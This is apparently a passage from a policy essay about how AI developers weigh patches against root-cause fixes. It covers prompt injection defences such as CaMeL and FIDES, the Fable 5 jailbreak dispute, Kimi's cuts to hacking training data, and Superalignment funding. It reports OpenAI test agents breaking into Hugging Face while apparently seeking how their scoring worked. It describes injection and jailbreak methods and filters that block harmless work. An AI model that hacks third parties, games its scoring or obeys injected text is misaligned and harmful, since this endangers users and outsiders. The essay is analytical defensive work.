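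The companies are at least looking for the cause, since OpenAI's researchers helped write both studies and Anthropic's helped with the second. OpenAI has also tried directly rewarding good traits, such as truthfulness and openness about uncertainty, in realistic situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results on one small open model, including better behavior in areas outside the training. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on other models, which they attribute partly to the quality of their own data.

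### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But it found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is closer to reward-seeking than to ordinary cheating.

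This time the harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not using these agents, so OpenAI could not rely on a customer's complaint to reveal the problem. California sued OpenAI on November 16, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of such failures, including those its customers never notice.

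## Prompt injection and the companies that sell guardrails

So far, little evidence supports the claim that someone earns recurring revenue from patches and would lose it if the failure went away. Prompt injection is a better test of that claim because a small industry sells protection against it.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them. OpenAI demonstrated this with its own browser agent. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

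Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything it reads along the way as one continuous string, as Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains. Nothing marks where the instructions end and the data begins. Older software can avoid a similar problem by sending a database its command and a customer's name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Training can teach a language model to give more weight to its user than to a web page, but that is only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative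 AI.

Prompt injection usually harms the customer who runs the agent. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a stranger's post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could lead a coding assistant to publish its user's private files. Customers therefore have a reason to want protection, but a victim may never learn of a theft.

### Attack, retrain, repeat

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company deals with it.

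1. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a model that attacks its own agent.
2. The attacking model tries out each idea in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage over real attackers.
3. When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and adjusts its monitoring and other safeguards.
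4. OpenAI releases the updated agent and starts again.

The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some led the agent through hundreds of steps. By December 2025, OpenAI had used these results to retrain the agent for all Atlas users.

This retraining changes the model, but it is a patch. The model still receives instructions and data in one stream, and OpenAI has to repeat the work as attacks change. The company compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

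Majumdar and Chavan made patching attacks one at a time conditional on the number of possible attacks being finite. OpenAI describes the places where its agent may encounter hostile text as "effectively unbounded". More red-teaming doesn't always help either, since a large collection of attacks may mostly repeat the same one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

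Even a defense with a high score can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that score for attacks hidden in outside material. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why a small failure rate matters more when someone is looking for the failures.

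Security companies often recommend an "AI firewall", a filter that checks material before the agent reads it, but these filters have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that they usually miss fully developed attacks. The best attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, and recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that standard tests often greatly overestimate how well defenses work because the attacks in them never change. One filter stopped every attack in a fixed test, but 28% succeeded once the attacks adapted.

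### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Another approach is to accept that the model can be fooled and design the system so that fooling it achieves little. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains the approach with the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss.

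1. The request goes to a "privileged" model, which never sees outside material. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to the boss's address.
2. Ordinary software, not a language model, runs the program line by line.
3. To format the entries, the program calls a "quarantined" model that can read text but cannot use any tools. The software stores its answer under a name. The privileged model can use that name in its program but never sees the answer itself.
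4. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each action, the software checks these labels against a rule for the tool involved. It might refuse, for example, to send an email whose text came from an untrusted source.

A malicious calendar entry can change the email's wording by misleading the quarantined model. But it cannot add a second email or change the recipient, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything opened the calendar. The rule in the last step determines whether the altered email goes out.

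CaMeL removes the route by which hidden text can give the agent new instructions, and it does not need to recognize an attack to do so. Neither new wording nor a change of model should defeat it. By the definitions used here, this is a root-cause fix in the design of the system, although both models remain weak at telling instructions from data.

CaMeL also has limits. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that it trusts whatever the user types, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents that can do less.

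### What the design costs

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do simulated office work, travel booking, banking and messaging. They blame many of the failures on a policy that treats all outside data as equally risky.

Microsoft's FIDES, a similar design, also uses labels, rules and a quarantined model, but it plans one step at a time. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) compared it directly with an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The first four rows of the table show the share of tasks each agent completed without any attacks. The last row shows the number of successful attacks in a separate test, excluding those the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

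| | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of its tasks across the four areas, and FIDES completed 50%. The FIDES rules stopped every attack even when added to an ordinary agent, but that agent completed only 42% of its tasks. The rest of the FIDES design therefore recovers some of the usefulness that strict rules take away.

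Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules exist to prevent. A person might follow a landlord's letter about the rent and ignore a suspicious line at the bottom. The rules can't distinguish the rent instructions from the suspicious line, because both come from the same untrusted file.

A more capable model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at working with text it could not see.

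These designs also need more computing. In tests reported in *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used more than seven times as many tokens as an unprotected agent (6.09 million versus 0.82 million). *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took roughly ten to a hundred times as long to run. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that 33 of the 41 defenses it counted needed extra computing.

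Browser agents are harder to protect in this way because they normally look at the screen after each click before deciding what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with alternatives for what the screen might show. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo.

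On tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected agent succeeded 57% of the time with five tries and 28% with one. It used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The design stops a hostile web page from giving the agent new instructions, but the page could still mislead it into taking the wrong branch of its own plan, such as one that clicks an advertisement.

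OpenAI launched Atlas after CaMeL appeared, but about three months before Foerster and colleagues published what they believe is the first adaptation of CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. So Atlas is not a clear case of a company choosing not to use a known fix.

Under the decision rule for patches and fixes, a company would treat the lost usefulness as a large safety tax that recurs with every generation. Customers notice at once when an agent fails at half of its tasks, but they may never notice the thefts it prevents. This alone would explain why a developer would prefer retraining and filters, even if nobody earned anything from prompt injection.

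### Protection as an option

By 2026, parts of these designs had reached products. In May, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Developers have to turn it on and label their data sources, and the software treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Once the agent reads something untrusted, everything it does afterward counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that material. This rule is safe but can block harmless actions.

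Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The experiment so far covers only selected tools. Microsoft also offers software that adds labels to other companies' tools. For each tool, someone must specify the format of its results, write a function that passes the labels along, and write or choose a rule. A large company may use hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect the rules to become inconsistent and hard to audit.

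Whoever labels data pays for the work, but much of the benefit goes to others. If an email service labels its messages properly, every agent that reads them becomes safer. Labels are also of little use until agents check them, and developers have little reason to make agents check labels that few services provide. Microsoft hopes to solve this by adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. A company that fixes a flaw inside its own model doesn't need other companies to adopt a standard.

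OpenAI has also moved toward limiting the damage. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a safeguard shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. A stricter setting called Lockdown Mode turns off risky tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. OpenAI began rolling it out to personal accounts, including free ones, in June 2026, and calls it "not necessary for most users". According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026), Lockdown Mode is meant to stop stolen data from leaving but does not prevent injections, which could still make an answer wrong.

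Both companies therefore offer firm protection as an option, and the customers who choose it give up some convenience. Everyone else relies more on the model's training. This may be a reasonable way to serve customers with different needs, but people who don't know about prompt injection are unlikely to turn on a setting that protects against it.

### What guardrail companies sell

Specialist companies sell filters, red-teaming tools, monitoring and compliance records to businesses that use agents. A seller might charge per check, so that its income grows as customers use their agents more, or by subscription, which brings in income until the customer cancels. Either way, a company that sells only injection filters would lose most of its business if agents no longer needed them.

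In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying a company in this market, Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. OpenAI said more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used the tools. It did not disclose the price. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* cited the data firm PitchBook's estimate that Promptfoo was worth $86 million after a funding round in July 2025. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* also cited PitchBook but gave a figure of about $119 million. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 mergers and acquisitions it tracked in 2025, up from eight the year before.

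OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who argued that businesses now demand red-teaming and monitoring before they let agents into their working systems. A company whose platform lacks these features has to acquire them or lose deals. So customers do pay for the kinds of safety that a supplier can demonstrate during a sale.

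Customers may not be able to tell which protection works. Economists who study computer security often compare its market to the one for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so will not pay extra for quality. Sellers then have little reason to offer it. The filter that stopped every attack in a fixed test would have looked perfect in a sales presentation. This market may be worse than the one for used cars, because sellers may not know how good their product is either.

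### Whether vendors could keep the problem alive

A company that sells only filters has no financial reason to want the cause of prompt injection removed, so the claim about recurring revenue is correct to that extent. But this incentive could keep the flaw in place only if vendors could prevent others from fixing it, and they don't seem able to. AI developers and the makers of agent toolkits decide how agents work, and any of them can use the public code for CaMeL and FIDES. Vendors might slow the change by advertising filters as sufficient or lobbying for regulations that require them, but they could not stop a determined developer.

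Some people in the security business have helped develop the alternative. Beurer-Kellner and one coauthor worked at Invariant Labs, and another did the research while at Lakera. Both companies sold security for AI systems. Several of Foerster's coauthors were affiliated with the company AI Sequrity.

Security companies can also make money from a fix. Tallam and Miller, of SentinelAI, proposed several additions to CaMeL. Two are ordinary guardrails, one that screens the user's request and one that checks the agent's answers. They also recommended software for managing the rules that each tool needs, and writing and auditing those rules could provide steady work for years. A vendor that can move into this work stands to lose much less from a fix than one that sells only filters.

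An AI developer that owns a security company could in theory have a stronger conflict of interest, since it also controls the model's design. But OpenAI would gain far more from agents that businesses trusted with their email and bank accounts than from selling tests for a flaw in those agents. It was taking in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and even the higher estimate of Promptfoo's value is little more than one day's revenue. Promptfoo's tools would also remain useful after a fix, because customers would want to check that the fix worked.

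The evidence therefore supports the claim that developers choose patches because they are cheaper and easier to show to customers. There is much less evidence that anyone leaves prompt injection unsolved to profit from it.

### How Google stopped patching the same bugs in Android

Google once faced a similar choice with Android, its operating system for phones. Programmers wrote much of Android in C and C++, which make it easy to write programs that read or change memory they should not. Attackers can use these memory-safety bugs to take over a device. For years Google found and patched these bugs and added protections to contain them. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these bugs by rejecting the faulty code before it can run.

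Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages instead of rewriting all of Android. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that involved memory safety fell from 76% to 24% over six years, according to *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by the time of Google's 2024 report (The Hacker News (2025)), so the share did not fall just because other kinds of bugs became more common.

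Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release. The Rust figure is very rough because it is based on a single bug, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code, but neither point easily explains so large a difference. One of Android's older protections would also have stopped attackers from using that bug, so Google kept such patches alongside Rust, which addresses the root cause.

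Vander Stoep does not say how much the change cost Google, which had to train engineers, build support for Rust into Android and keep maintaining the old code. But the old approach required continual patching, and its added protections slowed down both the software and its developers. Under the decision rule, this is a high recurring cost for the patch, which favors the fix.

Switching to Rust also made Google's engineers more productive. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These comparisons may overstate Rust's advantage if teams chose it for easier work, though Vander Stoep notes that many of the same engineers wrote both. If the figures are roughly right, the safer language saved engineering time, so Google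 received much of the benefit itself and did not need customers to pay extra for security.

Today's guardrail vendors are in much the same position as the companies that sell tools for finding memory bugs, which could not have stopped Google from choosing another programming language. But the fix is harder to adopt for agents. Using more Rust in a phone doesn't remove any of its features, while building an agent like CaMeL or FIDES reduces what it can do. Google could also start with its own new code, whereas a secure agent depends on labels and rules for tools that belong to many other companies.

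The drawbacks of a fix can shrink over time, though. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's review times improved so much between 2023 and 2024 because engineers gained experience with the language. The results with o1 suggest that secure agents will also lose less usefulness as models improve, and Foerster and colleagues expect the same. But better models make unprotected agents more useful too, so developers will have a commercial reason to switch to secure agents only if the gap in usefulness narrows.

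## The filters on Claude Fable 5

Unlike prompt injection, misuse mainly harms people other than the customer. If a model helps a customer break into a hospital's network, strangers suffer and the customer won't complain, so the pressure to prevent misuse has to come from somewhere else. In June 2026 it came from the US government, whose order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest public model three days after launch because researchers had found a way past its filters.

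### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with filters for dangerous subjects, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to vetted users such as companies that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the same price for both, so Anthropic apparently charged nothing extra for the less filtered version.

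Without the filters, Anthropic probably would not have released the model to the public in June. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Testers inside and outside the company, including US and British government teams, spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

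### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that an attacker might use to break in, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the researchers' report, officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. The government and Anthropic give different accounts of that day.

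David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic defended its decision by saying that the jailbreak was not serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. The privacy association IAPP quoted a senior White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also feared China might use Mythos or copy it.

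*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without detailing the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

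Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers.

Both sides may have been right about the jailbreak. Finding a few known flaws does little harm, but the jailbreak proved that the filters had a gap, and nobody could be sure within an afternoon how large it was. Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks checking and reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

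On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

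### How the filters work as a product

Fable 5's filters check what users ask and what Fable answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). The distillation filter mainly protects Anthropic's revenue, but it also has some safety value because a copy would lack Anthropic's safeguards.

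When a filter detects one of these subjects, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, and Anthropic keeps a customer who might have left after a flat refusal. According to Forrester, Anthropic said at launch that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions. That share varies widely between users. A biologist might lose access to Fable 5 for nearly all of a day's work, while someone who writes advertisements might never notice the filters.

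Cybersecurity is hard to filter because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
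| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, though some get blocked by mistake |

Anthropic blocks so many low-risk requests on purpose and calls them a safety margin. Suppose that 10 of every million requests are truly dangerous. A narrow filter might catch 9 of them and block 1,000 harmless requests. A wide one might catch all 10 but block 30,000 harmless requests, which is 29,000 more interruptions to stop one more dangerous request. These numbers are invented, but a similar trade-off exists whenever dangerous requests are rare. The interruptions harm customers and Anthropic, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. A company that cared only about sales would choose a narrow margin, unless it feared what regulators or the press would do after an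 attack. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than that of any earlier model.

Customers also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to study jailbreaks and look for patterns of misuse. It says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", presumably because many businesses don't want another company to store their data. The rule still applied to the latest version in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

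Running the filters also costs money, which Anthropic has worked to reduce. It describes a two-stage design in which a lightweight filter handles most conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter. It later developed filters that reuse calculations the main model has already made. This work improves the patch and reduces mistaken refusals. But under the decision rule for patches and fixes, a cheaper patch also makes a fix worth less to the company.

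### Launching with almost all biology blocked

At launch, Fable 5's biology filter blocked nearly every question on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that such a person can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Vaccine researchers, for example, sometimes have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. Teaching a filter to tell these cases apart takes time, so Anthropic released the model with a crude filter to refine later, rather than keep the model from everyone for what it estimated as "weeks or months".

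In the several weeks after releasing the model, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, asked experts to comment, created new training examples and retrained the filter. On August 7 it announced that the new version had cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, and it could help doctors with more of their work. But the filter still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company has since started a program that gives verified life scientists looser filters.

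So competition for customers improved this safeguard after launch, but mainly by reducing mistaken refusals. Legitimate biologists complain when a filter blocks them, while a dangerous request that gets through draws no complaints, at least until someone uses the answer.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how bad a jailbreak has to be before a company should withdraw a model. The AI industry had no agreed answer, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published a draft after Fable 5's return. It rates jailbreaks by Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores on four questions.

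1. How much does the jailbreak give attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker learn about it?

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that the developer cannot patch it soon. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is CJS-0 whatever the other answers are.

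That last rule would probably have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favor. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, it gave attackers nothing new. The rule is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to deal with first, and it could help a government avoid overreacting. But it makes a jailbreak's rating depend on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because ordinary scanning tools detect the flaw. Jailbreaks of Fable 5 will therefore score lower as other companies release more capable models, even if Anthropic changes nothing.

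### What Anthropic gains by keeping the ability

In earlier cases the failure was something no customer wanted, such as an invented fact or unfinished code. Here the ability that causes the failure is also part of the product. Companies use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If Anthropic removed the model's hacking skills, the public version would need fewer filters, but the company would have nothing special to offer these customers. Filters let Anthropic train one model and sell it both to them and to the public.

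The filters also let Anthropic sell the model sooner. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $890 million a week. If Fable 5 added a tenth to that, waiting eight weeks for a better safeguard would postpone about $710 million in sales. If filters cost 1% of Anthropic's computing bill, as in the earlier illustration, that would be $56 million a quarter. Both percentages are guesses, and some customers would have bought an older Claude model in the meantime. But the gap between the postponed sales and the cost of the filters is wide enough that a company under commercial pressure would need a strong reason to wait.

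Anthropic defends its approach on technical grounds. It suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks today, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It therefore combines filters with refusal training, limits on access and later analysis of stored conversations. It aims to keep easy jailbreaks narrow, make broad ones hard to develop and catch attackers who succeed.

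This is a good argument for using several layers on a model that already has dangerous abilities, but it does not show that the public version had to have those abilities. Anthropic could have waited, or tried to train a public version that knew less about hacking. The second option would harm more than Anthropic's business, because ordinary programmers would also lose help securing their software. Even a company with no interest in profit might therefore keep the ability and try to control who uses it.

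### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of cutting training data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, could not rely on filters in the same way. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, then run and modify it. Users who run it themselves can leave out a separate filter and train away the model's refusals, and Moonshot cannot monitor them or take the model back. So when Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

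Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability was an unintended result of Moonshot giving it more training in coding and other work. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in one stage of training and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each task.

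| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The scores for the older model and the rival come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Changing the training data is the right kind of measure for a root-cause fix, as defined here, because no prompt can restore what a model never learned. But the cuts removed only 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, about a sixth, so the model still learned most of the hacking skills.

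Later tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make the remaining ability look more serious. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic gives only to vetted users. Neither completed the hardest range. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, and that a successful run with Kimi cost about $42. In July, the US standards agency NIST had found that the previous Kimi model averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

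Removing dangerous knowledge has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Filtering suppressed the targeted knowledge about as reliably as safeguards added later, and the models kept their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A model that can search the web might also find the missing facts, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other defenses.

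The difference may have several causes. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi has nearly 3 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered the data before training, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so whatever K3 knew about hacking was already there. Dangerous biology may also depend more on particular facts, which a developer can find and delete, while hacking is closer to a skill that a model can develop by becoming very good at programming. If so, a developer couldn't remove much more of it without making the model worse at coding, which is what most customers pay for.

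Moonshot's own standard did not require it to go that far. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that, when announcing the model, the company said it aims not to release open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Like Anthropic's severity scale, this standard compares a model with what already exists. But the public can use the most capable closed models only through filters, and people who download Kimi face none. If Kimi becomes the new baseline, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in Fable 5 will count as less severe.

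### How far the business model decides

Where a company can put its safeguards depends partly on how it distributes its models. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and sells access to them, so it can filter requests, store conversations and update its safeguards overnight. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so its only way to prevent misuse by people who download them is to change the model itself.

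Whether a model is open or closed does not determine how hard its developer tries to prevent misuse. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi through its own service, where it could filter requests much as Anthropic does. But according to Faisal, AISI tested Kimi through that kind of access, and the model did not refuse any task. Anthropic could cut hacking material from the training of its public model and still use filters. Moonshot trained versions with and without the cuts to compare them, so making two versions is possible, at least in the later stages of training. A closed developer could sell the weaker version to everyone and the stronger one to vetted users. It would have to pay for some of the training twice, and Moonshot's results suggest that the weaker version would still need filters. A company that already has good filters may not find this worth the expense.

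According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. If this is true, Fable's distillation filter did not stop the copying, and some of the ability that Anthropic put behind filters helped build a model that anyone can run without them. Filters on one company's product cannot prevent the harms they target once a rival has an open model of similar ability.

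### What the government asked for

Sacks said that the government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nobody could have retrained a model of this size in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was demanding a patch or a shutdown. The dispute ended with a patch. Anthropic trained a filter against the reported technique, and the government lifted the controls. In Anthropic's account, neither side proposed removing the model's ability to hack.

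Officials had reasons to prefer this. Removing the ability would have caused a long delay, and the government wanted American organizations to have the ability for defense. It first allowed back Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Its main concern seems to have been who could use the ability.

The order also made filter failures much more expensive for Anthropic. If Fable 5 was worth $89 million a week, as in the earlier guess, 18 days offline cost about $230 million in sales. Like legal liability, that cost gives the company a reason to spend more on safety, but it resulted from a reported jailbreak, whether or not the jailbreak had hurt anyone. A developer that fears another order has good reason to find jailbreaks before others do and widen its safety margin. Anthropic has done both, and it now gives outside researchers' reports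 more attention through a public submission program. It has also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test the filters before a release. Cutting dangerous material from training would help less with such tests if most of the ability remained, as it did with Kimi.

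## Who pays for root-cause research now

In June 2026 Anthropic trained a filter against a newly reported jailbreak in less than three weeks. Research into why models misbehave can take years and may never produce anything a company can use, so someone has to keep funding it without results to show. OpenAI once promised to fund such research on a large scale.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team formed to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, led the team. OpenAI said it had no solution to the problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

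Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company revised every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between revisions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

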